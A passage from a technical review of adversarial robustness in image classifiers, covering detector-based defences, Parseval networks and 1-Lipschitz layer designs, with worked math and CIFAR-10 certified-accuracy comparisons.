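Tramèr used the result to test 14 published detectors, comparing each one's claimed robustness at ε with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. Twelve of the claims, including the one for Grosse and colleagues' rejection class, implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For one detector, the claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 75% for L2 perturbations up to 2.9, but the best classifier at half that distance reached only 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

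Tramèr argues that the classifier implied by such a detector would be a breakthrough even though it is impossibly slow, which could explain why nobody has built it. His reason is that robustness seems to be limited by data, not computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but falls short on new ones, and the slow classifier would need no additional training data. This evidence is not conclusive, because unlimited computation when classifying an image could still help.

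A detector can pass the test and still be evaded by attackers who know the model's parameters. This happened to the detector in *The Odds are Odd*, which claimed robust accuracy of at least 66% at 8/255, below the 79% that the best classifier achieved at 4/255. For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier on CIFAR-10, subtracting the classifier's clean error (7.0%), the false alarms (5.6%) and the missed L∞ attacks (57.2%) from 100% gives a robust accuracy of about 30%, which is plausible.

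Results for certified defences closely match the theory. Tramèr gave the certified accuracy of Sheikholeslami and colleagues' network as 37% at ε = 8/255, compared with 39% at 4/255 for a certified classifier without an abstain class. The network had 32% at 16/255, and the classifier had 33% at 8/255. The later gain from using several abstain classes is smaller under Tramèr's stricter definition, which counts an abstention on a clean image as an error. Under that definition, the robust accuracy of Baharlouei and colleagues' network at 16/255 can be no higher than its clean accuracy of 33.75%, which is almost the same as the classifier's 33% at 8/255.

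### Replies and other settings

Rejection could still help under the theorem, because tolerating twice the perturbation is a real improvement. When the best classifiers had robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255 and about 67% at 8/255, a detector could in principle have gained 12 points at 8/255 without implying a better classifier.

In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combined rejection with transduction, where the defender sees the unlabelled and possibly altered test images before training the final network. In theory, transduction alone requires that some classifier be robust at 2ε, whereas the combination requires only 2ε/3, so it can tolerate perturbations three times as large on the same data. The guarantee applies only if the defender can find a suitable classifier, and the search may fail.

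Their practical version trains adversarially on both the training images and the test images (transduction), then rejects any image whose predicted label an attack can change within ε/4. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training alone had 44.8% robust accuracy. Adding rejection raised this to 63.4%, with 38.4% of inputs rejected. Adding transduction as well raised it to 73.9%, still below the 79% ceiling, with 20.8% of inputs rejected.

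The test images contributed little to accuracy, which fell only from 73.9% to 72.5% when Palumbo and colleagues left them out of the training loss. In both cases the attacker had to choose the altered images before the final network existed, and could practise only on simulated copies. This secrecy probably explains most of the gain over ordinary rejection, and it would disappear if the attacker could obtain the finished network. The benefit of rejection alone is also uncertain. In another test, they measured a robust accuracy of only 45.8% when they used the same attack objective on an adversarially trained network with rejection.

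Abstention has a clearer advantage against an attacker who can move an input any distance, but only in random directions. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that this attacker defeats every classifier that cannot abstain, and that a classifier able to abstain performs well if the classes are reasonably far apart. Tramèr's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns attackers who can choose any direction within a fixed distance.

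In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) objected that most studies assign no penalty to rejecting a perturbed image, which encourages networks to reject slightly altered images that they could have classified correctly. Their method penalises rejecting small perturbations more than large ones, much as Hosseini and colleagues' NULL labels kept the original class for small changes. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the total loss, including the penalty for rejections, by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

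## Parseval networks and a penalty on each layer's weights

An abstain class changes which answers count as correct, but it doesn't limit how much each layer can magnify a small change. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that keeping the spectral norm of every weight matrix small might make networks more robust, but they gave no algorithm. In *Parseval Networks* (2017), Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues proposed one that needed little enough computation to run during ordinary training. It pulls the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer towards 1, so that the product of the constants no longer grows with depth. The last layer gets only weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

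Their theoretical argument starts from the training loss. If Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant and λ that of the loss function, then

average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + λ · Λ · ε

For the usual classification loss, λ is at most √2 in the L2 norm. With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, an attacker can raise the average loss by at most 0.14. With Λ = 100, the limit is 14, which is too high to give any protection.

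### The orthogonality penalty

For a layer with weight matrix W, the penalty is

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The penalty is zero only when WᵀW = I, which means that the columns of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. For any input x, such a matrix gives

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²

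so it never changes the length of a vector. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. If no vector changes length, all of these factors must be 1. For any other square matrix, the penalty equals (β/2) times the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ, so it discourages values below 1 as well as values above 1.

A matrix W with fewer rows than columns sends some directions to zero, so WᵀW cannot equal I. The closest it can come is to have perpendicular rows of length 1. Such a matrix is a Parseval tight frame, which gives the method its name.

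Cisse and colleagues decided against limiting only the largest singular value (the spectral norm) because they considered it impractical to compute after every training step. Limiting the length of each row takes little compute, but the spectral norm can still be large. A matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 10, because all 100 outputs respond to the same direction. Keeping the rows perpendicular prevents this.

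### The update after each gradient step

Training alternates between an ordinary gradient step on the classification loss and one step that reduces the penalty:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This second step keeps W's singular vectors and changes each singular value σ to σ(1 + β(1 − σ²)). It raises values below 1, lowers values slightly above 1, and leaves a value of 1 unchanged.

The penalty's exact gradient contains a factor of 2, which Cisse and colleagues absorbed into β. Brau and colleagues point out that plain gradient descent on the penalty, with the step size and β both set to ½, gives

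σ → σ(1 + ½(1 − σ²))

This is the Björck iteration, a 1971 method for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Successive steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Once the value is near 1, each step roughly squares its distance from 1. The starting matrix must not be too large, since a singular value of 3 would become −9 and keep growing in magnitude. Dividing W by an upper bound on its norm before the first step prevents this.

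Parseval training takes far smaller steps. Cisse and colleagues set β to 0.0003 for CIFAR and 0.0001 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. At 0.0003, one update moves a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.5001, but the updates add up over tens of thousands of training steps. If nothing else changed the weights, the distance between 1 and a singular value close to it would halve in about 1,155 updates, or three passes through the CIFAR training images.

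In large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues applied each update to a random 30% of the rows. Computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so this takes about 9% of the computation of a full update. Convolutional filters are small enough to update in full, with added computation that the team called negligible. Their networks also converged in fewer passes through the data than ordinary ones.

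### Convolutions and residual connections

A convolutional layer applies the same weights to overlapping patches of the image, so changing one pixel changes the layer's output in several places. In one dimension, a filter of width 2k + 1 uses each input value up to 2k + 1 times, so the layer's Lipschitz constant can be as large as √(2k + 1) times the spectral norm of its weights. Cisse and colleagues divided the layer's output by √(2k + 1) to compensate. For a 3 × 3 filter on an image, a pixel can appear in nine patches, so the corresponding factor is 3.

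This correction assumes the worst case. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, showed that the norm of a convolution lies between the norm of its weights and the corrected upper limit. After division by 3, a layer with 3 × 3 filters and orthonormal weights can therefore have a Lipschitz constant anywhere from ⅓ to 1. They also tightened the limit for filters that skip positions and so use each pixel fewer times.

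Residual networks need a separate fix, because they add the output of a block of layers to the block's input. If both terms have a Lipschitz constant of 1, their sum can have a constant of 2, and twelve such blocks in a row can reach 2¹², or 4,096. Parseval networks take a weighted average instead:

output = α · input + (1 − α) · block(input), with α between 0 and 1

The Lipschitz constant of this average is at most 1. The network learns the two weights, and after every gradient step the algorithm moves them to the nearest pair of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.2.

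### The 2017 results

Cisse and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained wide residual networks, with 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 layers for SVHN. In the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, Parseval training kept the singular values of the weight matrices tightly clustered around 1, whereas ordinary training spread them widely.

The attack was the fast gradient sign method. The table gives the size of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's L2 norm, converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios (50, 45, 40 and 33 decibels). Adversarial training replaced half of each training batch with one-step adversarial examples.

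| Dataset and training | Network | Clean | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Standard | 95.63% | 90.16% | 85.97% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 90.40% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Standard | 95.49% | 91.17% | 88.90% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Parseval | 96.08% | 92.51% | 90.05% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
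| CIFAR-100, ordinary | Standard | 79.70% | 65.76% | 57.27% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 66.41% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Standard | 79.23% | 67.06% | 62.53% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Parseval | 80.19% | 73.41% | 67.16% | 58.86% | 39.56% |
| SVHN, ordinary | Standard | 98.38% | 97.04% | 95.18% | 92.71% | 88.11% |
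| SVHN, ordinary | Parseval | 98.13% | 97.86% | 96.19% | 93.55% | 88.47% |

Parseval training slightly raised clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, which is unusual for a defence. It helped most against small and medium perturbations, with a gain of 10.8 points on CIFAR-100 at 1%. At 2.2% on CIFAR-10 it gained only 1.9 points, compared with 17.7 for adversarial training. Combining the two methods didn't always help. On CIFAR-100 at 2.2%, adding Parseval training to adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12.2 points.

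The weighted averages also seem to matter. With the orthogonality penalty alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2.2% was 61.38%, lower than with no defence.

Cisse and colleagues chose the one-step attack because its examples transfer between networks, so it represents an attacker who doesn't know the target network. But one-step attacks had already made bounded ReLU look more robust than it was, and even the largest perturbation they tested was small. It corresponds to an L∞ ε of about 0.01, a third of the usual 8/255.

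### Later tests with stronger attacks

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same 16-layer network on SVHN, with the same β, and attacked it with 100 iterations of Carlini and Wagner's method. The table gives each network's accuracy as the L2 size of the perturbation grows.

| L2 size of perturbation | Weight decay | Parseval | Spectral norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
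| None | 98.31% | 98.30% | 98.27% | 96.38% |
| 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% | 73.66% | 86.90% |
| 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% | 20.35% | 55.11% |
| 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% | 1.39% | 17.69% |

The Parseval network was slightly less robust than one with ordinary weight decay. A simpler penalty on the spectral norm alone made little difference either.

Tsuzuku and colleagues blame batch normalisation, which the Parseval bound leaves out. This standard type of layer divides each channel by its typical spread s and multiplies it by a learned factor γ. After training, it is a fixed scaling whose Lipschitz constant is about the largest value of |γ|/s across the channels. If the penalty makes a layer's weights ten times smaller, the spread of the layer's outputs also becomes ten times smaller, and dividing by it restores the original scale. The weight matrices can therefore be almost perfectly orthogonal while the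 network as a whole is as steep as before.

Their second objection, which applies even without batch normalisation, is that a small Lipschitz constant helps only if the margin doesn't shrink along with it. Dividing all the logits by 100 makes the constant 100 times smaller but, like Borji's scaling, stops no adversarial examples. Lipschitz-margin training therefore calculates a bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, including batch normalisation, and adds √2 · c · L to every wrong logit during training. The loss is then low only if the correct logit exceeds the others by a margin that a change of size c can't close. This lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5 from 21% to 55%.

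*Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) applied its own version of Parseval training to an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. It used a much larger β of 0.01, updated every row, and fixed both weights in each residual average at ½. Further tests of this version appear in *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020). Parseval training reduced the clean error from 11.9% to 10.3%, confirming the original finding that it improves ordinary accuracy. But under 20 steps of projected gradient descent with ε at 0.01, accuracy was 1.72%, compared with 1.18% for the undefended network. Cisse and colleagues had measured 69.10% at about the same perturbation size with the one-step attack. Most of the gap probably comes from the attack, although the networks also differ. In the same work, a network trained on projected gradient descent examples kept 32.78% accuracy at 8/255, a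 limit three times as large.

Parseval training again looked better against weaker attacks. The DeepFool results in *Graphs for deep learning representations* imply that it increased the median perturbation needed to fool the network by about a third. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 20.5% to 22.0%. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, it lowered clean accuracy from 52.1% to 48.1%, because no value of β that the experimenters tried worked well.

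The network's behaviour during training also suggests that its Lipschitz constant stayed large. In *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) compared the distances between training images of different classes. Some pairs are so close that a network can't classify both correctly with full confidence unless its constant is above about 4 in L∞. Parseval networks still drive their training loss to zero, which a strict limit on the constant would have prevented. Lassance and colleagues attribute this to the very small β as well as batch normalisation.

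### Encouraging a constraint and enforcing it

Even without batch normalisation, the penalty would not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1, because it competes with the classification loss. Suppose each gradient step on the classification loss pushes a singular value up by 0.001. With β at 0.0003, the penalty cancels that push only when the singular value reaches about 1.7. With β at ½, it would cancel the push at about 1.001, but it would also largely override what the layer had learned from the classification loss. Repeating the small update many times after each gradient step would also bring the weights close to orthogonal, but Cisse and colleagues found that this took too much computation, and it could undo much of the main gradient step.

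A convolution can be written as one very large matrix in which the same few weights recur. Brau and colleagues note that if we apply the penalty directly to this matrix, instead of using the √(2k + 1) correction, the iteration no longer reliably converges. One reason is that the term WWᵀW combines three convolutions, so updating a 3 × 3 filter would produce a 7 × 7 one, and cutting it back to 3 × 3 discards part of the update.

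Small errors in the spectral norms matter because they multiply across layers. If each of 28 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product is 3.9, and a certificate based on a constant of 1 would give a safe radius almost four times too large. Luo and colleagues still describe Parseval training in their 2026 review as a way to bound the spectral norms, but the trained weights are only approximately orthonormal, so a valid bound requires measuring the norms after training.

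Researchers also disagree about whether a layer's weights should be orthogonal. Tsuzuku and colleagues argue that forcing small singular values up to 1 prevents a layer from discarding irrelevant features, which an attacker can then exploit. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prefer orthogonal weights because a layer that shrinks some directions also shrinks the gradients passing back through it, which may leave the network's slope further below the allowed limit.

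Anil and colleagues use the same Björck iteration as part of the network. Training changes an unconstrained matrix, and on every pass the layer orthogonalises that matrix and applies the result to its input. The classification loss can therefore no longer move the weights away from the constraint, although the constraint is only as exact as the iteration. Anil and colleagues ran two or three iterations per pass during most of training and at least 15 at the end. Small singular values need the extra iterations, since one that starts at 0.01 takes ten to pass 0.5 and another four to come within 0.001 of 1. After training, the orthogonalised matrix can replace the original, so classifying an image takes no extra computation.

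## Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

Anil and colleagues' layer orthogonalises its weights every time it runs, so no gradient step can undo the constraint. Many later designs work the same way. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into a weight matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1. If the activations never increase distances either, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 1 for the whole network, whatever the value of θ. With this bound, proving that a prediction is safe takes only a subtraction and a division.

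### The margin certificate

Suppose a network F has Lipschitz constant L and gives its highest logit to class y. To change the label, an attacker has to close the gap between that logit and the logit of some other class j. This gap is the dot product of the logits with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. That vector has length √2, so a perturbation δ can change the gap by at most

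√2 · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

The label therefore stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

radius = margin / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top logit falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. With L = 1 and top logits of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. Researchers usually measure the certified accuracy of these networks at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a margin of only 0.2. This is an easy benchmark, since attacks on CIFAR-10 usually have an L2 limit of 0.5.

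Brau and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 and a 1-Lipschitz classifier on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz classifier had a margin of only 0.34, but this gave it a certified radius of about 0.24. The certificate shows that a prediction is stable within that radius, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong prediction gets a certified radius too.

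### From free parameters to safe weights

The simplest formula divides θ by its spectral norm. Computing the norm exactly at every training step takes too long, so designers estimate it with the power method, which multiplies a vector by θ and its transpose in turn until the vector points in the direction that θ stretches most. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and a starting vector with equal coordinates, the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, which approach the true norm of 2 from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping early therefore underestimates the norm and makes the certificates too large. Division also shrinks every direction equally, so the second coordinate here ends up at half its original size.

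Other formulas produce orthogonal matrices, which shrink nothing. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, describe several of them. The Cayley transform starts with A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For A = [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]], the two factors are

I − A = [[1, 0.5], [−0.5, 1]]
(I + A)⁻¹ = [[0.8, 0.4], [−0.4, 0.8]]

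Their product is Q = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]], a rotation by about 53 degrees. Its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular. Every θ gives an orthogonal matrix, because transposing Q swaps I − A with I + A and the factors cancel in QᵀQ. Gradient descent can therefore change θ freely.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is also orthogonal:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

For the same A, it gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC) uses this series, cut off after five terms in training and twelve when classifying. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) uses a third formula, which multiplies a free matrix V by the inverse square root of VᵀV, computed with ten steps of Newton's method.

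Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid both inverses and series. Their method, AOL, divides column i of a matrix P by

√(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)

The entries of PᵀP are the dot products between columns, so columns that overlap with others shrink more. For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the divisors are √(1 + 1) and √(1 + 2). The rescaled matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41, so it is 1-Lipschitz but shrinks one direction by more than half. If the columns are perpendicular, the formula only scales each one to length 1, and the result is orthogonal. Prach and Lampert found that training leads to nearly orthogonal matrices even though the method doesn't require orthogonality.

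Two other designs constrain a whole residual block. The convex potential layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b)

Parseval networks average a block's output with its input, whereas CPL subtracts a matched term from the input. With a single input, the slope is 1 where the ReLU is off and 1 − 2 = −1 where it is on, so its size never exceeds 1. In higher dimensions, every eigenvalue of the slope matrix lies between −1 and 1, so the same bound holds. The SLL layer, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces the spectral norm in CPL's formula with AOL's rescaling, so it doesn't need the power method.

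### Why convolutions make this expensive

A convolution with 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, but on a 32 × 32 image it acts as a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix, which has more than four billion entries. That matrix is too large to apply these formulas to directly at every training step, and orthogonalising the small array of filter weights doesn't make the convolution orthogonal.

Cayley and LOT layers use the Fourier transform, which splits an image into frequencies. If the filters wrap around the edges of the image, the convolution multiplies the c channel values at each frequency by a separate c × c matrix. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all of these matrices have norms of at most 1. For a 32 × 32 image, the layer has to constrain 1,024 matrices, one for each frequency. Converting the results back into ordinary filters would give filters as large as the image, so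 the network still has to use the Fourier transform after training.

AOL instead computes the overlaps from the filter weights. Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP) orthogonalises 2k − 1 small matrices with the Björck iteration and combines them into a k × k filter. Both methods produce an ordinary filter, so classifying an image takes no longer than with a standard convolution. SOC has no such filter to store, because it computes the powers in the exponential series by convolving each image repeatedly. CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer.

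These choices also determine how computation grows with network size. Doubling the number of channels roughly quadruples the computation in an ordinary convolution. The computation needed to prepare the weights grows eightfold for AOL, BCOP, SLL, Cayley and LOT, but not for CPL or SOC. For Cayley and LOT, it also grows with the number of pixels. However, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out, a network prepares its weights only once per update, regardless of how many images the update uses, so larger training batches reduce this computation per image.

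### ReLU and the absolute value

ReLU works poorly with constrained weights because it discards the part of a change that passes through units with negative inputs. Later layers in an ordinary network can amplify what remains, but those in a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so the network's slope and the gradients backpropagated during training both stay below the permitted limit.

The absolute value shows the problem. An ordinary ReLU network can compute it as

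|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A ReLU network can compute |x| with a first layer that turns x into (x, −x) and a last layer that adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Dividing both layers by √2 reduces each norm to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2. Anil and colleagues showed that no ReLU network whose layers each have a spectral norm of at most 1 can represent |x| exactly.

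Their replacement, GroupSort, divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each one. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns (3, 5) into (5, 3). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. To compute |x|, the first layer now produces (x, −x)/√2, which MaxMin turns into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The last layer then subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. The result is exactly |x|, and both layers have norm 1.

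Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Their proof relies on the networks being able to match any two values at any two points, as long as the Lipschitz limit allows it, and on the maximum or minimum of two such networks also being a GroupSort network. But the theorem assumes that the weights are constrained in a norm based on L∞, so it does not carry over directly to the L2 constraints that these classifiers use.

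Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, proved that when every layer is 1-Lipschitz in L2, MaxMin networks can't represent a zigzag function of one variable that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −½ and ½, and then rises again. The same holds for every activation made of two straight pieces, including ReLU. Prach and Lampert designed a three-piece activation shaped like the zigzag, with trainable corners, and proved that it can represent every piecewise-linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. But according to the thesis *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks*, the new activation barely improved the accuracy of robust classifiers, which suggests that something else limits their accuracy.

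Residual connections make ReLU usable again. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Their residual layers have the same form as CPL. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and no offset, one such layer turns (x, y) into

(x + ReLU(y − x), y − ReLU(y − x))

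which is the larger value followed by the smaller. A ReLU residual layer can therefore do exactly what MaxMin does. Any piecewise-linear 1-Lipschitz function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions with slopes of at most 1, so stacking these layers can reproduce it, and piecewise-linear functions can come as close as we like to any other.

This is consistent with the zigzag result, because Murari and colleagues require only the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz. Its first linear layer may stretch distances, whereas CPL networks usually limit that layer to norm 1, so the theorem does not cover them. A second construction explicitly limits all the weights and needs only d + 3 units per layer for d inputs, but some of its layers still have L2 norms above 1. For functions with several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that their networks can come close to the target but not that the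 networks stay 1-Lipschitz, and a classifier with one logit per class needs both guarantees.

### Training for a larger margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny certified radii if training doesn't produce large margins. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is poorly suited to producing them. An ordinary network can reduce this loss by making all its logits larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so even comfortably classified images keep a substantial loss and account for much of the gradient.

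One alternative is the hinge loss, max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin), which falls to zero as soon as the network can certify the image at radius ε. Prach and Lampert's 2022 loss is smoother. It subtracts an offset m from the correct logit, divides all the logits by a temperature t, and then applies the usual loss:

loss = −t · log p_y, where p = softmax((F(x) − m · e_y)/t)

Here e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the offset, the correct class's score has to exceed every other score by more than m, much as in Lipschitz-margin training. The temperature determines how sharply training concentrates on images whose margin is near or below m.

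In their 2024 comparison, Prach and colleagues set m to 2√2 · 36/255, or about 0.4, and t to ¼. With two classes, the loss then pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.83 at a margin of 0, 0.40 at 0.5 and 0.08 at 1. For the usual loss, with no offset and t = 1, the strengths are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.27. The adjusted loss therefore pushes the margin up hardest on images that the network can't yet certify.

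Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that the default temperature of 1 partly explains these networks' reputation for low accuracy. With a better setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network without residual connections reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a very low temperature, training behaves much as it does for an ordinary network, giving high accuracy and small certificates. A very high temperature maximises the average certified radius, counting wrong predictions as negative, but the classifier can then misclassify almost half its inputs even when the classes don't overlap.

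### Seven kinds of layer on equal terms

Papers that introduce new layers often use different architectures, losses and training times. Prach and colleagues compared seven methods in the same convolutional network, with the same loss and optimiser and 24 hours of training on one A100 graphics processor. They tested each method at up to four network sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method. They used the MaxMin activation after every layer, even CPL and SLL, which already contain a ReLU, because it performed better in preliminary tests.

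The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 for the best size of each method. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset with larger images.

| Method | Training time per pass | Extra work when classifying | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | About 3 times the usual | Repeated convolutions | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
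| CPL | Slightly above the usual | A second convolution | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | Much longer | Fourier transforms | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
| SLL | Near the usual for small networks | A second convolution | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | Near the usual for small networks | None | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | Much longer | None | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
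| Cayley | Much longer | Fourier transforms | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when computation is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when classification has to be fast. Memory use can rule out Cayley and LOT because it grows with image size, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes during training. However, CPL training is sensitive to the starting weights and failed with numerical errors for one of the CIFAR-100 networks.

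Prach and colleagues found no sign that AOL, CPL and SLL did worse than the orthogonal methods, as they should have if shrinking some directions left the early layers with too little gradient. Layers with a built-in path that passes the input through unchanged (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than those without one. Medium-sized networks usually performed best. Larger ones didn't necessarily do better, because they completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours.

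### BRONet

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, set out to make orthogonal layers cheaper. Their formula starts with a tall, narrow matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This is a reflection that reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. For V = (1, 1)ᵀ, the result is [[0, −1], [−1, 0]], which turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1) and doesn't change (1, −1). V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V of full rank always gives −I. A narrow V also saves computation, since the only matrix to invert is VᵀV, which has one row per column of V. One such layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, and it misses most rotations, but several layers in a row can represent more of them.

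The formula needs no iteration, so it has no error from stopping early. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's Newton steps could fail to give an orthogonal layer, even in 64-bit arithmetic, when training began from a standard random initialisation. For convolutions, BRONet still relies on the Fourier transform. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), the transform's complex-number arithmetic stops BRONet from taking full advantage of fast low-precision hardware. *LipNeXt* avoids the transform by making the optimiser keep the weights orthogonal.

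BRONet also uses a new loss, logit annealing, which keeps the offset and temperature and includes the multiplier (1 − p_y)^β to give less weight to images that already have a large margin. An earlier method rewarded larger margins without limit. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with the usual loss, 0.275 with the unlimited reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied less between images with logit annealing than with the unlimited reward.

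The next table compares networks on CIFAR-10 at three radii. The first four had no synthetic training images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| SOC with margin reward | 40 million | 79.1% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 38.1% |
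| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet with 4 million synthetic images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |

Without synthetic images, BRONet was the most accurate at 36/255 but 6.5 points behind AOL at 108/255. AOL gave up clean accuracy for larger margins, so a ranking at a single radius partly reflects how each team set its loss.

Synthetic images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points, far more than the choice of layer did. When Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of layer in the same architecture, all trained with synthetic images, certified accuracy ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for their own layer. That gap isn't purely due to the type of layer, because memory limits allowed only two LOT layers in the main part of the network, compared with twelve of theirs. On ImageNet, their new loss added 1.3 points at 36/255, while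 the new layer and a change to the architecture added half a point each.

More data therefore seems to help more than a better formula. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* also identifies the amount of data as a main influence on performance.

### Are global bounds too restrictive?

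A global Lipschitz limit applies everywhere, including regions that contain no realistic images. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that using the product of layer norms as the bound makes the limit even more restrictive. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST with a penalty on this product. Strengthening the penalty at first increased the size of the perturbations that could be certified, but beyond a point it only reduced clean accuracy. Certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, so the networks were underfitting.

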